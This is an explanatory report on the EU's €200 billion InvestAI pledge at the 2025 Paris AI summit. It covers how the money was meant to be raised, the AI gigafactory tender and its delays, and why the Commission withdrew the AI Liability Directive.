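# The EU's InvestAI Pledge at the Paris Summit and Its Turn Toward Competitiveness

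## What did von der Leyen announce in Paris, and why then?

On 11 February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, told a summit in Paris that the European Union aimed to mobilise €200 billion for artificial intelligence (AI) through an initiative called InvestAI. In EU finance, mobilising money means bringing about investment from all sources, including private companies and funds, so the EU never intended to spend €200 billion itself. Of the total, €20 billion was for AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for training the biggest AI models. In the same address, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she defended the EU's law on AI and promised to cut red tape.

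The Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes laws and runs most EU programmes, but its proposals become law only if the elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, approve them. Most of the EU's money comes from a seven-year budget, and the current one ends in 2027. A Commission President can therefore announce a target, steer some money within existing programmes and propose changes to a law, but cannot commit money from national governments or private investors.

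The law she defended, the AI Act, went through that procedure. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024. It sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few outright, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or rates people's credit, carry heavy duties, while most everyday uses carry few or none. Separate duties cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The Act applies in stages, and its first provisions, including the bans, began to apply nine days before von der Leyen spoke.

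### The road to Paris

Europe's worry about falling behind the United States and China predated 2025. *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), the European Commission's first AI strategy, put private investment in AI in Europe at €2.4–3.2 billion for 2016, against €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. "Amid fierce global competition, a solid European framework is needed," the Commission wrote. Companies and governments in the EU had together put an estimated €4–5 billion into AI research and development in 2017. The Commission wanted at least €20 billion by the end of 2020, and more than €20 billion a year over the following decade. Its own research programme was to supply about €1.5 billion over the first three years, so even then the plan relied mostly on money from other sources.

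Warso and Keseru's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026), a study for the digital-policy group Open Future, describes the EU's approach to AI as moving from regulatory in 2018 to industrial in 2025. The direction is right, but the 2018 approach was less regulatory than this suggests. Investment came first among its three aims, ahead of preparing workers and creating an ethical and legal framework. The Commission promised ethics guidelines and a review of existing rules, but not yet an AI law.

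Warso and Keseru call €200 billion a tenfold increase on the 2018 ambition, which is true of the target of €20 billion by the end of 2020. But the yearly goal of €20 billion would also add up to €200 billion over ten years. If the new money arrived within five years, the period that the private investors behind most of it have named, the pace would be about double the yearly goal.

By 2025 the official view of rules had clearly changed. In 2018 the European Commission described the EU's values-based approach to technology as a competitive advantage. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, came close to the opposite view. Von der Leyen had asked him in September 2023 to report on how the EU could sustain its growth, according to the Commission's web page on *The future of European competitiveness*, and he delivered the report a year later.

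In his report, the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), Draghi counted around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and over 270 regulators active in digital networks. He wrote that the EU's "regulatory stance towards tech companies hampers innovation". He cited the AI Act as an example because it puts extra duties on general-purpose models above a set threshold of computing power, which some leading models had already crossed. In person, he was blunter about the AI Act and the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) quoted him as warning that "we are killing our companies".

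Draghi also traced Europe's weakness in digital technology to a static industrial structure, with carmakers among the top research spenders for two decades, and to a home market still split along national lines, so his report is not mainly a case against regulation. Young firms therefore look to America for money and customers. He noted that AI start-ups in the EU drew 6% of global funding, compared with 61% for American ones.

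Draghi also wanted the public sector to do more. Training a next-generation model could soon cost $1 billion, and $10 billion by the end of the decade. He recommended significantly increasing AI computing capacity at the centres run by EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers. He cited EuroHPC and CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva, as examples of what countries can achieve together. Both things von der Leyen offered in Paris, more computing and lighter rules, were already in Draghi's report.

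On 29 January 2025, two weeks before the summit, she presented the Competitiveness Compass, a five-year plan for the Commission that builds on his analysis. In *EU Commission aims to simplify its way to future growth*, Euronews journalists Corlin, Hodgson and colleagues (2025) found that the package emphasised simplification and sorely lacked new ideas. Simplification is the Commission's word for cutting the cost of complying with EU rules; critics often call it deregulation.

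The EU has since made uneven progress on Draghi's recommendations. *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes progress as slow after more than a year, during which economic security and digital sovereignty became higher priorities. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Competitiveness the European Way* (2026), which tracks 27 of his measures on AI and advanced technology, finds the most progress on those driven by legislation and capital, and the least on those that depend on coordination or on reforms to raise demand.

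The Compass explains why a Commission President would talk about competitiveness in February 2025, but not why she would announce a figure as large as €200 billion. The announcements of the preceding three weeks are more relevant to the size of the pledge. On 21 January President Donald Trump appeared at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to present Stargate, a joint venture to build AI data centres, as Just Security reported. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) put the companies' intended investment at $500 billion over four years, with $100 billion to be invested immediately. The US government did not promise to spend this money.

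On the Sunday before the summit, President Emmanuel Macron told French television that France would announce €109 billion for AI. "Europe is going to speed up, France is going to speed up," he said, according to Daily Sabah's *Macron unveils ambitious $112 billion AI investment plan for France*. He called the sum France's equivalent of Stargate, and per inhabitant the two are roughly equal. Most of the money was for data centres, and SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025) reported that €30–50 billion of the total would come from the United Arab Emirates.

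In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the European working meeting* on the eve of the announcement, von der Leyen told leaders and chief executives that leading AI companies had announced similar projects in the US. In the European version, she said, computing power "won't be a monopoly of a few". Most of the plan's substance predated Stargate, however. In January 2024 the Commission had launched its AI factories, computing and support centres built around Europe's public supercomputers, and Draghi had asked for more computing that September. The rival announcements probably influenced the plan's timing and headline figure more than the idea behind it.

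### The speech

France hosted the summit on 10 and 11 February, with India as co-chair. It followed AI safety summits at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul, as the European Commission explained in a notice of 7 February 2025. Von der Leyen spoke straight after US Vice President JD Vance, who warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI sector, according to the AFP report in Fortune, *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment* (2025).

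Von der Leyen said past summits had "focused on laying the groundwork for AI safety", while this one was "focused on action". She described the consensus that AI will be safe as something governments had already built. She had also just told the audience that three new generations of ever more powerful models had come out since the first summit, and that some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year. She treated this progress as a reason to accelerate, though it could also be a reason to check whether the safety groundwork still held.

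Von der Leyen was upbeat about Europe's position. She said the AI race was "far from over" and that Europe should concentrate on bringing AI into industry, where it has manufacturing data and know-how that others lack. She named three marks of a European brand of AI: use in complex industrial applications, cooperation across countries and disciplines, and open source. This focus on industrial use fits a little awkwardly with the new infrastructure she then announced, which was for the frontier work of training very large models. She linked the two by saying that every company, not only the big players, should be able to get the computing power it needs.

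Von der Leyen began with the existing programme, saying that the EU had set up "a record of 12 AI factories" and was investing €10 billion in them. "This is not a promise – it is happening right now", she said. That was a generous description, since the evening before she had described seven as up and running and five as in the making. *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the European Commission press release that accompanied the Paris speech, says the Commission had announced seven in December and would soon announce the next five. According to Warso and Keseru, the €10 billion runs from 2021 to 2027, covers supercomputers as well as AI factories, and combines EU, national and private contributions, so it was not a new sum from Brussels. Von der Leyen also said it would unlock more than ten times as much private investment, but she gave no calculation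 for this.

The next step up was gigafactories, which von der Leyen compared to CERN. She wanted to "replicate the success story" of the laboratory, where scientists from many countries share a machine that few of those countries could afford alone. The comparison fits shared access and pooled talent better than ownership and funding, since member governments pay for CERN and its purpose is basic research. Von der Leyen had acknowledged this difference the previous evening, when she said that the gigafactories needed more capital and that the private sector would have to be fully involved. In the closing session she again called for public and private capital, but no longer presented this as a difference from CERN.

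Von der Leyen ended this passage on computing centres by discussing the AI Act. She said that AI needs people's confidence and has to be safe, and that the Act was meant to provide "one single set of safety rules" for 450 million people in place of 27 national regulations. She added that "safety is in the interest of business". In the next sentence she conceded that "we have to make it easier" and promised to cut red tape.

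Von der Leyen's defence of the rules and her promise to lighten them came a few seconds apart, but they do not strictly contradict each other. A government can keep a safety requirement while dropping a form that firms fill in to show they meet it. A single European rulebook is also a kind of simplification, and it answers Draghi's complaint about fragmented national requirements. But von der Leyen named no article of the AI Act, deadline or paperwork that she wanted to change, so listeners who wanted a firm AI Act and those who wanted a thinner one could both leave satisfied. She also did not mention withdrawing a proposed law on AI liability, which the Commission listed for withdrawal that evening, or amending the AI Act, which it proposed in November.

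In Paris von der Leyen defended the AI Act by appealing to public confidence, the single market and the interest of business. Her address does not contain the word "rights", although in 2018 the European Commission had tied its legal framework for AI to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The omission proves little about policy, because this was a short speech to political leaders and technology executives. The programme also included a panel on trustworthy AI governance the day before, where Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, was due to appear.

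Von der Leyen mentioned the €200 billion only near the end of her speech. She welcomed a pledge of €150 billion from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies and investors, and said that InvestAI could "top up by EUR 50 billion". She called the result the largest public-private partnership in the world for developing trustworthy AI.

### What the press release added

The speech contained no numbers for the gigafactories, but the European Commission's press release described a new €20 billion fund to finance four of them. Each would have around 100,000 of the latest AI chips, about four times as many as the AI factories then under construction. Together they would have around 400,000 chips, and if the fund were split evenly, each site would receive €5 billion. The centres would specialise in training the most complex models, for breakthroughs in fields such as medicine and science.

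The fund was to have layers of shares with different levels of risk and return. The EU budget would take on some of the risk to make it easier for other investors to join, and the Commission's initial money would come from existing programmes. Nadia Calviño, president of the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, added that her bank was "stepping up support" for AI but gave no figure. The Commission named no sites or opening dates.

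## Where was the €200 billion to come from, and how much has been committed?

Private companies and funds were to supply three-quarters of the €200 billion, and the public record does not show how much of their money has arrived. The firmest figure for public money is the roughly €1 billion that the EU has committed to the gigafactories from its current long-term budget. It hopes to provide up to €4 billion more from 2028.

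Investors in the EU AI Champions Initiative said they had earmarked their €150 billion for AI in Europe over five years. Of the Commission's €50 billion top-up, €20 billion was for gigafactories. The Commission did not itemise the other €30 billion in the Paris speech or the press release. Warso and Keseru, who mapped EU funding for AI in June 2026, identify the gigafactory money as the only distinct component of InvestAI.

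### The investors' pledge

Despite its name, the EU AI Champions Initiative is led by an American venture capital firm, General Catalyst, and the New York investment firms Blackstone and KKR play key roles, the journalist Mark Halper reported in Communications of the ACM's *Can EU’s €200B ‘InvestAI’ Initiative Close Europe’s AI Gap*. Its roughly 70 members include some of Europe's largest companies, such as Airbus, Siemens, SAP and Volkswagen. The group has also lobbied on the AI Act.

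Halper asked where the money would come from and learned little. EU officials declined several requests to discuss their progress in lining up contributors, and a spokesperson referred him to the Champions' pledge. The Champions also declined an interview, but their spokeswoman wrote that "the key capital allocators stand ready to activate €150 billion" and gave no details. Alexandra Mousavizadeh, who runs the London AI consultancy Evident, told Halper that InvestAI was "highly bureaucratic" and that she saw no evidence of money moving fast enough.

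The silence proves little by itself, since investment firms rarely discuss deals before they sign them. A bigger problem is that the pledge has no baseline. General Catalyst, Blackstone and KKR would presumably have invested something in European AI without InvestAI, and nobody outside these firms can tell how much of the €150 billion is additional. Even if all of it were new, it would come to €30 billion a year, while private investors put $109.1 billion into AI in the United States in 2024, according to the Stanford University figures that Halper cites.

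### The public share

In a layered fund like the one the Commission planned for the gigafactories, holders of the riskiest shares typically take the first losses. Suppose a fund holds €10 billion, including €2 billion of first-loss shares owned by the EU. If its projects lose €1 billion, the EU bears the whole loss. Private investors lose money only when losses exceed €2 billion. A pension fund that would refuse to back a gigafactory on ordinary terms might accept these, but taxpayers would bear the first losses if the project failed.

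The real fund has no such numbers yet. In December 2025 the Commission signed a memorandum with the European Investment Bank and its risk-finance arm, the European Investment Fund. The memorandum named the three as partners but did not set how much each would contribute. Six months later, Warso and Keseru found that the fund still had no final legal or financial structure.

The fund's first money was to come from existing programmes, including Horizon Europe, which pays for research, and Digital Europe, which pays for digital projects and has its own budget line for AI. The fund was to rely mainly on InvestEU, a guarantee from the EU budget that allows the European Investment Bank and other lenders to lend and invest more than they otherwise could. Member states could also add some of their cohesion money, which the EU provides to reduce gaps between regions. InvestAI therefore began by redirecting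 EU money rather than adding to the EU budget.

In this kind of finance, announced totals can be far larger than the public money behind them. The bank's European Tech Champions Initiative, a separate scheme despite the similar name, invests in funds that back growing technology companies, including AI companies. For its second round, the bank and its risk-finance arm have committed €1.25 billion of their own. They aim for €15 billion over the life of the scheme and project up to €80 billion of investment once other investors join in. That projection is 64 times the committed sum. It may prove right, but it depends on decisions that others have not yet made.

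### Why the money is hard to trace

Warso and Keseru examined whether outsiders could check the EU's claims about AI investment. They reviewed the EU's spending databases, the European Investment Bank's disclosures and the commercial services that track private deals. They judged each source by its coverage, quality and frequency of updates, and tested whether they could download its data in bulk. They left out spending from member states' own budgets, so even a complete version of their map of AI investment would miss part of the public money.

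They found that how much detail is public depends heavily on who manages the money. When the Commission pays a research group directly, the payment appears in a public database. The European Investment Fund invests in companies through venture capital funds. It publishes the amount it puts into each fund and the names of the companies, but not how much each company received. The European Innovation Council, which buys shares in young technology firms, needs a company's consent before it can publish the investment.

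Funding announcements mix budget ceilings, guarantees, targets and private pledges, and some present previously announced money as new. In 2018 the Commission planned to invest at least €1 billion a year in AI, mainly through Horizon Europe and Digital Europe. According to Warso and Keseru, it later announced the same amount from the same programmes as a new milestone.

A common label for AI spending would solve part of the problem. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's finances, recommended that the Commission tag support for AI by the same criteria in every programme. The Commission refused because of the cost and burden. It also rejected AI-specific performance targets, arguing that existing indicators were enough. National ministers in the Council backed the Commission that November.

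The Commission's objection has some merit, because AI is often one component of a hospital or factory project, and officials would have to decide how much of the project to count. But three months after the Council's decision, von der Leyen announced a €200 billion target for AI. Without a common label, neither the Commission nor its critics can reliably add up the EU's contribution toward that target.

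### The gigafactory tender

The gigafactories are the best-documented part of InvestAI. In 2025 the Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in setting them up. It planned four sites when it announced InvestAI in Paris, and in 2026 it raised that number to as many as seven.

The Council gave the plan a legal basis in January 2026 with Regulation 2026/150, which added gigafactories to the work of EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing joint undertaking. The regulation capped the EU's contribution to all of EuroHPC's work, including gigafactories, at €4.12 billion. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the regulation also lets the EU and the participating states support a site either by helping to pay for the computing equipment or by promising in advance to buy an equivalent amount of computing time.

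EuroHPC chose advance purchase for the tender it opened on 30 July 2026. Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), a group of companies and other partners raises the money for a site, which EuroHPC expects to cost at least €4–5 billion. The group has up to 18 months from signing its contract to start operations. The EU and the states start paying only once the site is operating, in instalments over five years and at a price agreed in advance. In return, they get computing time for users such as researchers, public bodies and small companies.

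This is almost the opposite of the layered fund, in which the EU would absorb losses to protect private investors. Here the companies carry the risk of building the site, and the public pays only once it works. The promise of public customers should still make it easier for the companies to borrow.

The EU may buy computing time worth at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. Participating states must at least match the EU's contribution. If they contribute the same amount, together they could buy computing time worth up to 34% of the equipment's cost. The companies pay for the building and the running costs. EuroHPC divided the tender into Lot 1, for four medium sites, and Lot 2, for three large sites.

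| | Each medium site | Each large site | All seven sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU money from the current budget | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| Possible EU money from 2028 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million | up to €4 billion |
| Maximum EU total | €500 million | €1 billion | €5 billion |

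Member states match the EU's €5 billion, which makes €10 billion of public money. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports another €20 billion from private investors, bringing the total to the €30 billion in many headlines. That total is consistent with seven sites at €4–5 billion each. The private €20 billion is different from the €20 billion fund that the Commission announced in Paris.

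The EU may never reach its €5 billion maximum, even if the money is available. Because of the 17% limit, a large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on computing equipment to qualify for the full €1 billion. That is more than EuroHPC's minimum estimate for an entire site.

Most of the EU's share is also uncertain. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, noted that only about €1 billion of it was committed. EuroHPC JU describes the other €4 billion as indicative. That money depends on the EU's long-term budget for 2028–2034, on a successor to EuroHPC and on whether the companies meet their obligations.

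Even the €1 billion has been committed but not yet spent. EuroHPC JU expected to select the winners in early 2027 (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Public payments start only when a site opens, so most will probably fall in 2028 or later. The €1 billion is also not the total for InvestAI, because Horizon Europe, Digital Europe and InvestEU support AI through other channels.

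Some accounts in mid-2026 gave the minimum chip numbers as 25,000 and 40,000, and others as 75,000 and 100,000, which caused some confusion. Both sets are correct, because the lower numbers apply when a site opens and the higher ones apply after an expansion that depends on the post-2027 money. JUPITER, the German supercomputer that EuroHPC uses as its benchmark for Europe's most powerful AI factory, has the equivalent of about 24,000 chips. A medium gigafactory could therefore open with about as much computing power as JUPITER, and may stay near that size if the later money does not come.

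The tender's total of 600,000 chips can't be compared directly with the 400,000 promised in Paris, because the units differ. The Paris figure was for the latest chips, while EuroHPC counts in equivalents of the H100, an older chip from the American company Nvidia, so a site with newer and faster chips needs fewer of them.

### Delays and reluctant bidders

Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October, EuroHPC moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids three weeks before the original deadline is weak evidence that companies lack interest, since they often file complex bids at the last moment.

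On 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 to give member states time to finish their national budget procedures and submit financial commitments, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). A project needs matching money from at least one state, so a slow national budget can hold up a consortium that is otherwise ready. Large sites kept the December deadline. For technical reasons, EuroHPC also discarded every bid already in its system, including drafts, and asked bidders to resubmit.

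At least two groups were working on bids for AI gigafactories in November. Spain's bid brings together Telefónica, the construction company ACS, Santander, the AI company Multiverse Computing, the state technology company SETT and the Catalan government. In September it was far from meeting the EU's deadlines, according to Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). Two months later the authorities approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land for the site in Móra la Nova, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026). Nokia, Telia and three other companies teamed up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic site, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026).

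Bernhard's *Ausverkauft* reports that Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, said in November that he was somewhat disappointed by the tender and that the company had not decided whether to invest. He had understood that public customers would fill 30–35% of a site, but now calculated 10–15% at most. He said his investors could not finance a gigafactory on those terms. His estimate needs some caution because Deutsche Telekom is a potential bidder and would benefit from better terms. But on either figure, private customers would have to fill most of a site.

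### The dispute over American cloud companies

EuroHPC's rules allow some of those customers to be American. The specifications require a company under European control to lead a gigafactory project, and the site's own operational data to stay in the EU and under EU law. But large international cloud companies may become anchor customers, big early buyers that make a site easier to finance. They may run the capacity they rent in their own way, and the services they sell from it need not meet the same sovereignty conditions.

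Open Future objects that the companies with enough demand to make such sites profitable will probably include those whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. It cites the Commission's own analysis for a proposed cloud law, which found that data centre operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because doing so brings a faster return.

EuroHPC JU justifies the exemption on commercial grounds, since big cloud companies can help a site open and cover its costs in the first phase. Bidders must still plan to widen their customer base within Europe and to have European software running within four years of opening. User screening covers the whole site, including the capacity that cloud companies rent, and a public board must approve any access agreement with a non-EU entity that raises security concerns. These controls address who uses the machines and for what, but they do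 much less about the economic dependence that worries Open Future, because a site that relies on one or two American customers for its income will find it hard to turn them away later.

Excluding those customers would make the financing harder still, unless European demand is larger than EuroHPC assumes. There is some evidence that demand is growing. Deutsche Telekom opened an AI computing centre in Munich in February 2026, whose customers include Siemens and Daimler Truck, and it had sold out by November. The company is now doubling the number of chips and raising the site's capacity to 20 megawatts. However, a medium gigafactory, once expanded, would need about 120 megawatts. Ferri Abolhassan, the board member responsible for the Munich centre, said that money, land and even electricity were available, but that everyone who offered them asked whether he could find enough customers.

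## Why did the Commission drop the AI Liability Directive?

The Commission said it dropped the directive because it saw no prospect of Parliament and the Council agreeing on it. The proposal was indeed in trouble, but the Commission's new focus on competitiveness probably also made it easy to give up. Many people suspected American pressure because US Vice President JD Vance had attacked European regulation in Paris only hours before the withdrawal became public, but the evidence for this is circumstantial.

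### What the directive would have changed

The AI Act aims to prevent harm, but it does not compensate people who suffer it. Victims mostly depend on national law, which usually requires them to prove that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused the damage. According to the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), that can be nearly impossible when a company's mistake causes harm through an opaque AI system. The Commission therefore proposed letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Once a victim had proved fault, courts would also presume that the fault had led to the AI system's harmful output, unless the defendant showed otherwise.

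Suppose a woman applies for a job online and the employer's screening software rejects her automatically. She suspects it marks women down because its developer trained it on the records of a mostly male workforce. Without the directive, she would typically have to show that the developer was careless with its data, that this led to her rejection, and that the rejection cost her money to win damages from the developer. The developer holds most of the evidence for the first two points. The AI Act requires it to keep records but gives her no right to see them. EU equality law helps her somewhat against the employer, who must prove there was no discrimination, but only once she has found and presented facts that suggest it.

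With the directive, she could ask the developer for the relevant records and, if it refused, ask a court to order their release before she filed a claim for damages. She would need enough facts to make her claim plausible. The judge could order the release of only what was necessary and proportionate, and would have to protect trade secrets. Records showing that the training data fell short of the AI Act's quality requirements would establish fault. The court would then presume that the bad data had led to her rejection, as long as this was reasonably likely. The developer could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the software also rejected men with the same qualifications. She would still have to prove that the rejection caused her loss.

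If a recruiter had made the final decision after reading the software's recommendation, the directive might not have helped the applicant. The Commission excluded such cases because it thought harm from a human decision was no harder to trace than usual. In Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), Cristina Frattone objects that people often rely heavily on a system's assessment without scrutinising it. Frattone thinks judges could have closed this gap by reading the exclusion narrowly.

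The Commission had chosen a fairly mild remedy. It decided against reversing the burden of proof, which would have made companies prove they were not at fault, and it put off the question of liability without fault until a review five years after the rules took effect. It also presented the directive as good for business. It cited a 2020 survey in which 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, making it the one named most often. The Commission warned that without EU action companies would face 27 different liability regimes, and it estimated that common rules would add €500 million to €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025.

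### From the Paris speech to the final withdrawal

Vance said in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he wanted to see a "deregulatory flavor" in the summit's conversations, as The Hill's *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit* reported. He also complained that foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, according to Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*.

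That evening, hours after von der Leyen promised to cut red tape, the Commission published its 2025 work programme (Agence Europe, *European Commission proposes to withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive*). Some accounts give the date as 12 February, when Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič presented the programme in Strasbourg. The annexes (European Commission, *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025*, 2025) list 37 pending proposals that the Commission intended to withdraw within six months, including the AI Liability Directive at number 32. The Commission gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason and said it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. It used identical wording for a proposal on patents, so this was hardly a firm promise of a replacement.

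The list was not yet final. Kroet (2025), in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*, reports that Šefčovič called it an invitation to debate and said that Parliament and the Council could persuade the Commission to keep a proposal by showing that they would do extensive work on it. The final list, in the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), includes the liability directive but omits five of the original 37 proposals, including one from 2008 on equal treatment. The Commission approved the directive's withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published the notice in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October, which is why some sources date the withdrawal to July and others to October.

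Parliament could have challenged the withdrawal in court, but its Legal Affairs Committee voted against doing so on 3 December 2025, by an overwhelming majority according to MLex's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*. Frattone had written in Verfassungsblog that, based on an earlier case, the EU's top court would probably uphold the withdrawal unless the Commission had failed to justify it properly.

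### American pressure, a weak proposal or new priorities?

The suspicion of American influence rests mainly on timing. In *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*, Datta and Hartmann (2025) reported for the news site Euractiv that the Commission added the directive to the withdrawal list in the final version of the programme, after the criticism in Paris. LexisNexis' *EU to withdraw AI Liability Directive unless Parliament and Council commit* (2025) also describes a last-minute addition, but attributes it to pressure from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's own technology chief.

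A late addition suggests that the Commission had not settled the matter long before, but it does not show who prompted the change. Vance's speech is an unlikely trigger, because a few hours is very little time to alter a programme that the whole Commission has to adopt. Adamson and Madhani's account of the speech also does not mention the liability directive. But the Trump administration had been in office for three weeks and its dislike of European technology rules was well known, so the Commission could have wanted to please Washington before Vance spoke. In a parliamentary debate a week later, one speaker said that pressure was coming from "global allies" as well as industry (Euronews, 2025). That remark shows what people in Brussels believed, but it does not establish why the Commission acted.

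Virkkunen denied that the Commission had yielded to Trump. She told the Financial Times that it was dropping the proposal because it wanted to boost competitiveness by cutting bureaucracy, according to Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump*. Officials would probably deny yielding whether or not it was true. Her stated reason is more useful than her denial because it differed from the one in the work programme.

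There is better evidence that the proposal was already struggling. Parliament and national governments had put it aside until they finished the AI Act, and the Commission sent them an updated version in July 2024. By February 2025 the Council had held only preliminary discussions, according to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's history of the file. Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes diplomats as indifferent. Some questioned the need for the directive, since the EU was revising the Product Liability Directive to cover software. Even Axel Voss, the German centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the proposal, had worried in 2024 about the overlap, though he saw enough gaps in the product rules to continue.

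In January 2025 Kosma Złotowski, who was handling the proposal for Parliament's consumer protection committee, called it "premature and unnecessary" in a draft opinion. The committee adopted that view in May and called on Parliament to reject the proposal. In the committee, Voss's group, the centre-right EPP, opposed the proposal, as did the liberal Renew group and the far-right Patriots. Together with Złotowski's conservative group, they hold a majority of the seats in Parliament, so to win a full vote Voss would have had to persuade many of his own colleagues.

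The directive could still have passed. On 21 January Voss had set out a timetable for adopting it by February 2026, and on 3 February he opened a six-week consultation, according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025). The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal eight days into that consultation. Poland, which chaired Council meetings in the first half of 2025, had also expressed interest in continuing. Šefčovič said the listed proposals had been stuck, sometimes for many years, but much of the delay on this one came from a deliberate wait for the AI Act. The Commission described several other proposals on the list as "blocked", but not this one.

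The proposal also had flaws that made agreement harder. Frattone points to vague thresholds, such as the requirement that a claim be plausible, and to the lack of a common definition of fault. EU countries have long struggled to agree on liability law of any kind. The essay concludes that the proposal's future "did not look so bright before the summit", but allows that American opposition may have influenced the decision. These weaknesses explain why the Commission could drop the directive with little political damage, but not why it did so that week.

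The Commission's change of priorities partly explains the timing. *2025 Commission work programme* (Anglmayer and Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke, 2025) found that competitiveness and simplification shaped the whole programme, the first of von der Leyen's second term. More than 40% of its 52 major new initiatives came under competitiveness. The Commission wanted to cut companies' recurring administrative costs by 25%, or €37.5 billion, by the end of its term. It had first set a 25% target, for reporting requirements alone, in March 2023, well before Trump's return to office.

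Still, a general wish to simplify does not by itself explain why the Commission withdrew a liability law. The directive would have required no regular reports from companies, and most would have felt its effects only if someone sued them. The Commission listed it under "Protecting our democracy, upholding our values", not among the withdrawals related to competitiveness. The connection with competitiveness comes mainly from Virkkunen, and if LexisNexis is right that she pressed for the late addition, her account is the most direct evidence available of a motive. Most likely, the Commission's leaders wanted fewer digital rules and chose a proposal with few defenders. American pressure may have strengthened that wish, but the withdrawal makes sense without it.

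### Reactions and Virkkunen's defence

Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake". He said that it would bring legal uncertainty and a "Wild West approach" that would benefit only Big Tech, while smaller European companies struggled with 27 national systems. He also blamed lobbyists, saying in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* that technology companies were terrified of being held accountable and that the Commission had "caved". He offered no evidence of any specific intervention by them. He made a stronger argument about the law itself, that liability rules apply only after someone has suffered harm and so add no further checks before a product goes on sale.

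In April 2025 several consumer and civil society groups, including the European Consumer Organisation, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Mozilla Foundation, urged Virkkunen to start drafting new rules immediately to replace the directive, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Voss and the Italian socialist Brando Benifei also wrote to the Commission, warning of legal fragmentation and weaker protection for people harmed by AI systems.

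The technology industry was pleased with the decision. Daniel Friedlaender, the head of the lobby group CCIA Europe, asked the Commission to go further by reviewing all its pending proposals and focusing on simplifying existing rules. But Ani Nozadze, a compliance specialist, told the IAPP that fewer EU rules can leave businesses with a patchwork of national ones, which is especially expensive for small companies. The Commission had made much the same argument in 2022.

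Virkkunen defended the decision before the Legal Affairs Committee on 9 April, as *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules* (Kroet, 2025) reports. "With a directive, member states implement the rules in different ways," she said, and she preferred regulations, which apply directly and identically everywhere. She had a point, since the proposal explicitly let countries keep rules more favourable to victims. But the Commission had chosen a directive so that the new rules would fit into national legal traditions, and withdrawing the proposal left the differences between countries in place. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, said he was "very puzzled" by the reasons for the withdrawal. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, supported it and said that product liability and national law already gave consumers enough ways to claim.

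Virkkunen also said the EU should fully implement the AI Act before proposing anything new. That could take a long time, especially since the Commission later proposed delaying parts of the Act in its digital omnibus on AI.

### What the Product Liability Directive covers

Hahn's argument depends largely on the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. A victim does not have to prove that the producer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. The revised law treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Under the revised law, courts can also order producers to disclose evidence. In technically complex cases, they can presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely.

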